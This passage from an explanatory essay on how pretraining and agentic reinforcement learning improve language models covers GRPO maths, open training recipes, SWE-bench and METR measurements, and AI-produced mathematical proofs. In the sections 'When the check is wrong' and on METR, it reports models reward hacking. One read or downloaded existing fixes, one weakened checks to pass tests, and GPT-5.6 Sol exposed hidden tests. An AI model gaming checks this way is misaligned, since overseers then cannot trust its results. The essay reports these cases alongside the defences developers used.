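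The larger DeepSeek-V4 model trained on 33 trillion tokens, about a ninth of that stock. If a developer used nine times as much text and increased parameters in equal proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, training would take about 80 times the compute. The stock therefore has enough text for nearly one more step beyond DeepSeek's run as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

The answer depends heavily on what counts as usable text. LeCun estimates that nearly all publicly available online text comes to 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which is less than DeepSeek has already used. Closed models may have used more of the available text than DeepSeek. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a speculative forecast on the forum LessWrong, assumes that leading developers have enough data for their 2026 models but will need 4.5 times as much as they have for their 2028 models. A data shortage is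 therefore more convincing as a forecast for the late 2020s than as an explanation of what happened to GPT-4.5.

### New base models in 2026

Several developers seem to have kept training new and larger base models, which they would have had little reason to do if scaling up pretraining had stopped producing better models.

Google may never have turned away from pretraining. Kourabi and Patel say that it gained more than any other company from scaling up pretraining, and that Anthropic and xAI gained from it too. They estimate that post-training for Gemini 2.5 Pro took less than 5% as much compute as pretraining. They think Google used more post-training compute for Gemini 3, but still little compared with other laboratories. If these outside estimates are roughly right, Google kept up with its competitors while relying mainly on pretraining, during a period when OpenAI relied mainly on RL.

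OpenAI returned to pretraining with GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described the model, codenamed Spud, as "a new base, as a new pre-train" (quoted in Thompson, *GPT 6*, 2026). According to The Next Web, OpenAI says GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-5.4 on a range of agentic tests while using fewer tokens. Either a stronger base model or better post-training could produce that result, and OpenAI has not separated their effects.

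The published numbers for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview are guesses. A comment on *My picture of the present in AI* suggests about 10 trillion parameters, based on the memory of the Google chips that might run the model. The LessWrong forecast assigns 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to a model it identifies only as "probably Mythos 5", Anthropic's later release.

OpenAI has said more about GPT-6 Astra, but not enough to settle the question. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists pretraining, RL and alignment as the areas the company invested in. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that, at the launch, OpenAI called Astra the product of its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer asked whether Astra was a new pretrained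 model. Brockman declined to discuss internal details and added that much of the compute goes into safety and alignment.

The number of GPUs gives only a rough idea of the scale. Epoch AI's earlier analysis takes an H100, an older Nvidia chip, to perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and assumes that training uses about 30% of that capacity. A hundred thousand of them would then produce

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP a month

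Six months at this rate would come to about 5 × 10²⁶. Nvidia's chief executive says in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* that Astra ran on the newer Grace Blackwell hardware, so the true rate was probably higher. OpenAI has not said how long the run lasted or how it divided the time between pretraining and RL. Thompson's unofficial dates for the pretraining are about January to July 2026.

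As of October 2026, no public compute estimate appears to exist for any closed frontier model released that year, beyond speculation of this kind. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity five leading developers use for research, training and inference, but only as company totals. The available statements support Epoch AI's prediction that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5, and suggest that OpenAI again considers pretraining worth paying for. They can't show whether the larger runs delivered the gains the old trend would predict, because that requires knowing the base model's training compute and its performance before post-training.

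### Better models from the same compute

Pretraining can also improve without more compute. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. Meta exceeded that with Llama 4 Behemoth, which did not clearly beat its rivals. Some of the progress in those years came from RL, but some came from better architectures and data.

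One architectural improvement is sparsity, where a model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. According to the LessWrong forecast, a model that uses one parameter in eight performs about as well as one that uses them all and is trained with three times the compute. For a model that uses one in thirty, the figure is about six times. A commenter on *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead* estimates that Kimi K2, a sparse Chinese model from 2025, used 100 to 200 times less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

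The effect of better data is harder to express as a multiple. The Decoder observed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet outperformed GPT-4.5 in many areas despite being much smaller, and suggested training data as a likely reason. GPT-4.5's knowledge ended in October 2023, and developers had since made a lot of progress with synthetic data, which is text written by models for use in training. The two models also differed in post-training, so the comparison doesn't show how much the data contributed.

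Synthetic data can be more useful than the human text it supplements. A developer might ask a model for worked solutions to mathematics problems, discard those with wrong answers, and train the next model to predict the rest. These solutions include intermediate steps that people often leave out, and Malach's proof suggests why such steps make a task much easier to learn. Synthetic data also makes the 300 trillion tokens a less rigid limit. But where no program can check the answers, the next model may learn the first one's mistakes. Rewriting existing text also adds no new facts about the world.

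Synthetic data also makes compute harder to count. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute that went into a large model if the large one wrote its training data. The same problem arises in crediting progress to one stage of training. Kourabi and Patel report that developers save trajectories from RL and use them in the mid-training of later models. Part of a new base model's improvement may therefore come from RL on its predecessors, even if its own training was entirely next-token prediction.

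## How does agentic training work?

Agentic training changes the same weights as pretraining, but the training text comes from the model's own attempts at tasks. Software repair is the standard example because a test suite can score each attempt.

### One training step on a bug

Suppose a calendar library miscounts the days between two dates whenever the period includes 29 February. The environment contains the library's code, a description of the bug, a test that currently fails, and a sandbox, which is an isolated machine where the model can run commands and edit files.

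The model writes some reasoning and then a command, perhaps to run the failing test. The harness runs the command and adds its output to the model's context. The model reads the error, opens the file that counts the days, changes a line and runs the test again. It continues until it declares the job finished or reaches a length limit. The environment then runs the whole test suite. The attempt scores 1 if the failing test now passes and nothing else has broken, and 0 otherwise.

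The model makes eight attempts, each with a fresh copy of the code. The attempts differ because the software samples tokens at random. Say two succeed. Of the other six, four never find the faulty function, one breaks a different test, and one hits the length limit. Training makes the tokens the model wrote in the two successes more likely and those it wrote in the six failures less likely. It doesn't do this for the tokens in error messages and file contents, because the model didn't write them.

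A real training step covers many tasks. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two open models from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes steps with 1,568 tasks and 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 trajectories. The trajectories average 110,000 to 150,000 tokens each, so one step uses around 3 billion tokens.

### From scores to weights

Training needs a way to turn one score into a change in billions of weights. The usual method is the policy gradient, "policy" being the RL term for the model's way of choosing actions. If p(o) is the probability that the model produces attempt o, and R(o) is that attempt's score, the average score is

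J = Σ p(o) R(o)

Only p depends on the weights. Since the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p, the direction that raises the average score fastest is an average over the model's own attempts, which a developer can estimate by sampling a few:

∇J = E[ A · Σ ∇ log p(oₜ | everything before oₜ) ]

Here E means the average over attempts, oₜ is the t-th token the model wrote, and A is the advantage, which measures how much better the attempt scored than expected. (Replacing R with A makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average direction.)

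Pretraining uses the same sum to raise the log probability of every token in a document. With A fixed at 1, the update would be the same as pretraining on the attempt. Increasing A makes the update larger, and a negative A reverses its direction. The test suite affects training only through A, so any program that returns a number could replace it.

To compute A, the developer needs an estimate of the expected score. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains, an older method called PPO trains a second network for this, usually about as large as the model itself. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) uses the average of the other attempts at the same task, together with the attempt in question:

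Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

For the calendar bug, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and each failure has (0 − 0.25)/0.43, or about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. Other results give different values:

| Successes in eight attempts | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
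|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success or failure therefore has a strong effect on the weights. Some recent recipes, including those in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) and *MiMo-V2.6*, subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. In the calendar example, the advantages would then be +0.75 and −0.25, and tasks that the model solves about half the time would have relatively more influence on the weights.

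GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If the model spends its first twenty commands reading the wrong file and still succeeds, those commands become more likely too. Over many attempts this mostly cancels out, because pointless reading appears in failures about as often as in successes. But the signal for any one decision is weak when an attempt contains hundreds of decisions. Xiaomi therefore treats some tokens separately, giving malformed tool calls no credit in successful attempts and an extra penalty in failed ones.

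Attempts at long tasks also take very different amounts of time. Across 25 of Xiaomi's data sources, the average duration varied by a factor of 66. Waiting for the slowest attempts would leave chips idle, so training may update the weights while an attempt is still running. To correct for this, training multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the current weights to its probability when the model wrote it. Xiaomi initially ignored tokens whose ratio was below 0.2 or above 5, because the model that wrote them was too different from the current one.

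### Tasks that teach nothing

When all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, each score equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero and the weights don't change. Xiaomi's software discards such groups and samples others to fill the batch.

This is why RL needs a capable starting model. If a model solves a task with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶. That is 81% when p is 10%, 15% when p is 1%, and 0.16% when p is 0.01%. In the last case, the model would learn from only two or three of the 1,568 tasks in one of Xiaomi's training steps.

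Developers choose tasks accordingly. *GLM-5* reports that for its reasoning stage, Zhipu kept mathematics and science problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but stronger models from OpenAI and Google could. DeepSeek kept a synthetic task only if its model solved it at least once in 100 attempts. Developers can also raise p before RL begins. DeepSeek had examples of reasoning without tools and of tool use without reasoning, but few that combined them, so it wrote prompts that asked for both. The model then combined them occasionally, which was enough for RL to build on.

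### Preferences, answers and actions

Developers used RL on language models before they used it to train agents. In RL from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and RL trains the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. A language model can also make the comparisons. For R1, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair four times and kept 66,000 pairs in which one reply clearly won. It used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of the final RL stage, because it found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking, where the score rises without the replies improving.

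RL on single-answer problems, the simplest kind of RLVR, replaces the reward model with a program that checks the final answer. The checker is harder to exploit than a reward model, but the model being trained gets no new information while it works on a problem.

Agentic RL gives the model new information after each action, so it can find and correct mistakes during an attempt. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) makes the same distinction, excluding both RL for aligning models with human values and RL that only improves scores on static benchmarks. The boundary isn't perfectly sharp, since a model may use a tool such as a Python interpreter to solve a mathematics problem with a single answer.

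### R1-Zero and R1

The best-documented experiment with RL on single-answer problems is DeepSeek's R1, which the company released in January 2025 and later described in *Nature*. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying RL to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. It skipped supervised fine-tuning because the researchers suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit what the model tried, partly because people often leave out the steps where they check their work.

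The prompt required the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for using the tags. A program checked mathematical answers against the known result and ran code against test cases. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts.

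On AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. The last two scores are far above the average human competitor's.

The chains of thought also grew steadily longer during training, although the reward didn't favour length. Longer reasoning lets a transformer do more operations in sequence, so a model that gets more answers right when it writes more will learn to write more. Accuracy and length both jumped after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. The model increasingly checked its results and tried alternative methods. In one example, it squared both sides of an equation, got a fourth-degree polynomial, then wrote "Wait, wait" and went back to the original equation. The word "wait" suddenly became more common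 at one point in training.

R1-Zero skipped fine-tuning, but it had still learned from examples of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the base model's pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. The experiment shows that RL can greatly improve a strong base model using only a check on its answers. AIME accuracy alone can't show whether RL added an ability or made an existing one more reliable.

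R1-Zero's output was also unpleasant to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English in one chain of thought. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 by alternating fine-tuning with RL. The table gives scores after each stage, with R1-Zero for comparison. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers the model's replies to another model's.

| Model | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 | SWE-bench Verified | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
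|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL only | 77.9% | 43.2% | 24.7% |
| R1, first version | Fine-tuning on thousands of readable examples | 59.0% | 39.6% | 50.1% |
| R1, second version | RL on reasoning, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 44.6% | 55.8% |
| R1, third version | Fine-tuning on selected outputs and general data | 78.1% | 45.6% | 62.1% |
| R1, final | RL on reasoning and everyday requests | 79.8% | 49.2% | 87.6% |

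R1 improves on R1-Zero mostly in the quality of its everyday replies. Their AIME scores differ by less than one problem out of 30, and R1-Zero scored higher on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (88.1% to 78.8%) and on GPQA's science questions (75.8% to 71.5%).

R1 couldn't use tools. DeepSeek also did little RL on software engineering because running the tests took too long, so R1 wasn't hugely better at it than DeepSeek-V3. Agentic training recipes since then have mostly been attempts to solve this problem by building enough environments and running them fast enough.

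### Two open recipes

DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that, for *DeepSeek-V3.2*, it had collected millions of reported issues from the code-hosting site GitHub, each paired with the change that resolved it. After filtering these pairs, it used an agent to install each project and get its tests running. DeepSeek kept an environment only if the original fix made at least one failing test pass and caused no passing test to fail. The final collection contained 24,667 software tasks, along with 50,275 search questions and 5,908 problems in mathematics, logic and data science for which the model could run code.

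DeepSeek also had an agent invent tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check. In one, a traveller from Hangzhou wants a three-day itinerary that never repeats a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, that day's two restaurant meals together must cost less than 350 yuan. Finding a plan requires searching a huge number of combinations, but a short program can check any proposed plan. The agent built the database, the tools, a sample solution and the checking program, then made the task harder in stages. This produced 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. The tasks were difficult but not out of reach. On a sample of 50, DeepSeek's previous model succeeded 12% of the time and GPT-5 62%.

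DeepSeek spent more than 10% as much on post-training as on pretraining. The finished model solved 73.1% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 49.2% for R1, though the base model had also changed. In a smaller experiment to isolate the effect of the synthetic tasks, DeepSeek applied RL to the fine-tuned model on those tasks alone, and its scores rose substantially on three tool-use benchmarks. An earlier model given RL only on search and coding showed no such improvement. The variety of environments seems to affect at least how widely the gains spread.

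In its 2026 recipe, Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which has 1.02 trillion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Generating attempts and updating the weights each accounted for about 44% of that cost, and grading accounted for the rest. Xiaomi hasn't published the cost of pretraining on 30 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, pretraining would take about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On H100 chips running at 30% of capacity and priced at $2 an hour each, that would cost roughly $14 million, so RL may have cost nearly a fifth as much as pretraining.

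In Xiaomi's own tests, the model's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, rose from 58.4% to 72.6% during RL. The comparison is between versions of one model in a single run, so RL is clearly responsible for the gain. But the model also generally wrote more tokens per task as training went on, so some of the improvement may come from more inference compute. In a separate test of training with several harnesses, the model's average score with three harnesses it hadn't trained with rose from about 50% to 66%, which suggests that it hadn't merely adapted to the software used in training.

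### When the check is wrong

Agentic training depends on the verifier, the program or model that produces the score. A test suite can reject a correct solution because it requires a particular function name, or accept a wrong one because it doesn't cover the case that fails. To find such errors, Xiaomi had an agent try each coding task four times, then had a second agent judge each solution and compare its judgement with the test results. Xiaomi also ran the original fix eight times to exclude tests that pass or fail at random.

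A model can also pass a good test suite without doing the work. One of Xiaomi's tasks was to fix a bug in pytest, a widely used testing tool. The model installed a newer release of pytest in which the bug was already fixed and read the answer there. In other attempts, it downloaded the corrected file or looked up the published fix. RL makes such shortcuts more likely because they score 1.

Xiaomi removed later versions from each project's history and cut off network access. It then had another agent search the environments for remaining leaks, and repeated the clean-up until that agent found none. During training, a grading model set the reward to zero for any attempt it identified as cheating. Confirmed cases stayed below 2% of attempts, excluding any cheating the grader missed.

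Code can pass its tests without cheating and still be poor. In an experiment with the smaller MiMo model, training on test results alone increasingly produced code that suppressed errors or relaxed checks to pass the tests. To counter this, Xiaomi had the grader compare all the attempts at a task and shift some of the positive advantage from the worse passing solutions to the better ones. The model then tended to write smaller and more precise changes. But the score now depended partly on a model's rating of code quality, which brings back some of the weakness of preference training.

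### Copying what reward has found

Once RL has produced good trajectories, a developer can train another model to imitate them. To make R1's third version, DeepSeek had the second version answer many questions and kept the best answers for fine-tuning, a method called rejection sampling. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, reports that this dataset had about 800,000 examples, including some unrelated to reasoning. DeepSeek also used distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, to give smaller models strong reasoning abilities. The distilled models outperformed the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models.

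To build V3.2, DeepSeek trained specialist models, each with large-scale RL, then trained a general model on examples the specialists generated. The general model was only slightly worse than each specialist in that specialist's area, and further RL closed the gap.

GLM-5's final distillation stage is closer to RL, because the student writes the text and the teacher only assesses it. In this method, called on-policy distillation, the advantage in the policy-gradient formula becomes

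Aₜ = log (teacher's probability of the token / student's probability of the token)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is +0.69. If the student gave it 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the advantage is −1.39. The student gets a separate signal for each token, so Zhipu needs only one attempt per task instead of a group. This stage restores skills the model had partly lost during later training.

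These methods all adjust the log probabilities of tokens. The main differences are who writes the text and how strongly training pushes each token:

| Method | Who writes the text | Weight A on each token |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning | People or another model | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | The model or an earlier version | 1 if the attempt passes, 0 if it doesn't |
| GRPO | The model | The attempt's score relative to its group |
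| On-policy distillation | The model | How much likelier the teacher finds the token |

Training recipes also combine them within a single stage. Zhipu's fine-tuning examples include trajectories from RL-trained models, with the mistakes left in. Zhipu sets A to 0 for the mistaken steps and 1 for the rest, so the model learns to recover from errors without learning to make them.

This matters for the claim that pretraining alone is sufficient. If a small model can learn to reason by predicting R1's tokens, the next-token objective didn't prevent it from reasoning before. It lacked text with the right intermediate steps, and RL had to find many of those steps first.

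This makes it hard to separate the contributions of next-token training and RL, as Xiaomi's figures show. Xiaomi's previous model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, scores 19.0% on DeepSWE. Its successor scored 58.4% before RL began, after pretraining, mid-training on agent trajectories and a short round of fine-tuning. So about three-quarters of the improvement came from next-token training, before the new model's RL stage. Xiaomi doesn't specify which models wrote the trajectories, but if those models had been trained with RL, some of that improvement came from RL as well.

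## What does progress in code and mathematics show?

Language models have made their clearest recent gains in code and mathematics, and both fields suit their training unusually well. People have written a great deal of both, including millions of bug reports stored on GitHub alongside their fixes. A program can check much of the work without a human judge. Problems in both fields also split into steps that a model can learn and test separately. In the review that Willison quotes, Karpathy says that models trained on checkable puzzles learn to break problems into intermediate calculations and develop strategies for going back and forth to find a solution.

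A reliable checker supplies the reward during training and lets a program discard failed attempts during use. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, 3,000 attempts will include a solution about 95% of the time, and the checker will find it. So some of the progress in code and mathematics comes from using more compute to run the models.

Code and mathematics are therefore a good test of the method. Most other fields are less favourable to RL on language models, so if it had failed here, there would be serious doubt about the route claim. Success is weaker evidence that the method works generally. When a company chooses its next product, for example, it gets one result, perhaps years later, and can't go back and try the other choice.

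### SWE-bench and its faulty tests

In October 2023, Carlos Jimenez and colleagues introduced SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. In each task, the model receives an issue that a user reported and has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. The best model at the time, Claude 2, solved 1.96%. In December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 73.1% of SWE-bench Verified.

The rise from 2% to 73% overstates how much the models themselves improved. Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers screened to remove unfair ones. Claude 2 also had to answer from files that a search program picked out, whereas later models could open files, run tests and try again. Even so, the models had to learn to use those tools well, and the easier subset can't account for most of the rise.

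OpenAI stopped recommending the benchmark in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the company audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. Of those, at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every task might score only about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training, which raises their scores. By 2026, a difference of a few points between two top models could reflect memorized tasks or luck with faulty tests.

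### Tasks measured in human hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, keeps many of its tasks private and measures progress on a scale with no maximum score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages their successful times. It then runs each model six times on every task and, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of the human time. This is equivalent to

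p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and k is 1, the model has an 80% chance at a one-hour task and a 20% chance at a 16-hour task.

The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and agents usually finish much faster than people do. The horizon also averages over very uneven performance. For example, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

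In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated values for 14 models using a larger set of tasks. The first four values below come from that work, and the next two come from METR's later measurements.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
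| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 200-fold in 35 months, or one doubling every four and a half months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* had found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, and attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes. The argument from compounding errors implied that such improvements would be hard to get.

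The individual values are rough. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's older set of tasks, and changing the tasks raised it by more than half. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake, and this lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%.

METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, probably because too few of the tasks are long. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to one half, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. If the model passes nearly all of them, the curve fitted to its results reaches 50% beyond the range of the data, and a few results can change the estimate substantially.

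Cheating can also change a model's measured time horizon. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, Sol hid code in an intermediate submission to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

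METR has since added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If the report is right, the trend has continued past the range the old tasks could measure.

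Even a model with a one-week horizon can't necessarily replace an employee for a week. METR compares models with people who are new to a project, like a contractor on the first day. Someone who already knows the code would need less time for the same task, so the model's horizon is shorter when measured against that person. METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear success criteria, unlike much paid work.

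### Agents that mostly work

Programmers noticed that coding agents had improved in late 2025. *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (Willison, 2026) dates the change to November, when it says agents went from "often-work to mostly-work". Willison says he could then rely on them for daily work, instead of spending much of his time fixing their stupid mistakes. He credits OpenAI and Anthropic's use of RLVR through most of 2025, especially in combination with their own coding harnesses. *November Inflection* (Fowler, 2026) quotes Adam Tornhill, who wrote his last line of code by hand around the same time, after almost four decades of programming.

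A steady improvement in reliability can feel sudden because errors compound. If a job needs ten correct changes in a row, an agent that gets each change right 90% of the time finishes 35% of such jobs unaided, while one that gets each right 97% of the time finishes 74%.

Willison's account is good evidence that the agents became more useful, because he and others changed their own way of working. It is weaker evidence that RLVR was the cause. The improvement came after a year of RLVR, which fits his explanation, but the developers also changed their models and harnesses in other ways during that year.

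More code doesn't necessarily mean more useful software. Over the Christmas holidays, Willison had an agent write a version of JavaScript in Python, and later admitted that nobody needed a "buggy, slow, insecure half-baked implementation" of it. He quietly retired several other projects from the same weeks.

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a similar gap in larger-scale research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise correspondingly. At the upper figure, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra code may improve existing products without leading to a new release. But someone also has to decide what to build, review the result and find users. If those tasks don't speed up, faster coding mostly leaves more work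 waiting at those steps.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* goes further, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He says that real research tasks are much messier than METR's. In OpenAI's own work, the length of task that models could complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. The two measurements aren't strictly comparable, because people change which tasks they give agents as the agents improve. But his figures are a reason to treat METR's horizon as a measure of well-specified tasks rather than everyday work.

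### From Olympiad problems to open ones

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students. It scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that Google DeepMind announced the same number of solutions soon afterwards. OpenAI's model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). Three former medallists graded the proofs.

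Olympiad proofs were harder to train for than AIME problems, whose answers are numbers that a program can check. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that a month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao thought Olympiad problems were too difficult for AI, partly because nobody could hire enough people to grade the proofs during RL. OpenAI has not explained how it solved this problem. OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek said that the model had "very little IMO-specific work", and that the same RL system had helped train ChatGPT Agent and a model that came second in a programming contest. Outsiders can check the published proofs but not his account of the training. If his account is accurate, one general method produced gains in both mathematics and programming.

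The problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath are much harder, but a program can still check the answers. Its top level, Tier 4, has research-level problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best model scored about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Between those dates, Epoch AI corrected the benchmark after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Faulty problems can't explain the low score in 2025, because a perfect solver would still have scored 58% if 42% of Tier 4 had been impossible to get right.

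Unlike benchmark problems, open problems have no known answer. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only very slightly faster than n, with an exponent that approaches 1. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements with about n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a positive constant. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports that the mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. The difference is tiny for any number of points one could draw, but it contradicts the conjecture because the exponent stays above 1.014 instead of approaching 1 as n grows.

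More results followed quickly. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI credits an early version of Astra with the solutions and says the tokens needed to find all ten would have cost roughly $2,000. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving this problem, one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems.

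On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each family settled one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems. OpenAI says a single agent answering a single prompt produced nearly all the results, whereas its Navier–Stokes proof took a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat the claim about single agents as unverified until OpenAI releases the model.

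It is also hard to tell how difficult the problems were. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians suspect the model itself posed some of them, because the questions were so specific or contradicted what experts believed. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve, which would show the limits of its ability better than another few hundred successes.

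The most famous result came from Anthropic, whose mathematician Levent Alpöge worked with Claude and released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function that describes how the prime numbers are distributed. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026), Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced me", he wrote, and supplied key steps. Because an expert guided the work, the result isn't evidence that Claude could have found the proof alone.

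### Who has checked the proofs

Most of these proofs are too long for anyone to have checked by reading. Mathematicians rely instead on Lean, a programming language in which an author writes out every step of a proof and software rejects any step that doesn't follow from earlier ones. Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so someone still has to check that this statement correctly expresses the original problem.

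The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers did this for Alpöge's 17 million lines of code within about a day. The statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, a shared library that experts had already vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem proved in the code matched Mathlib's statement. Several independent programs then checked the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. These programs worked on an inert copy, so malicious code in the original couldn't interfere. The communities said they were fully confident that the proof is correct.

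Outsiders have checked the other results much less evenly.

| Result | What outsiders had established by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Unit distances, May | Nine mathematicians verified the proof and wrote a companion paper |
| Navier–Stokes, September | A team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean proof and the written paper don't match, though Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem |
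| 722 manuscripts, October | OpenAI withdrew three and revised 14; about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory, October | Five physicists confirmed that the Lean statement matches the problem |
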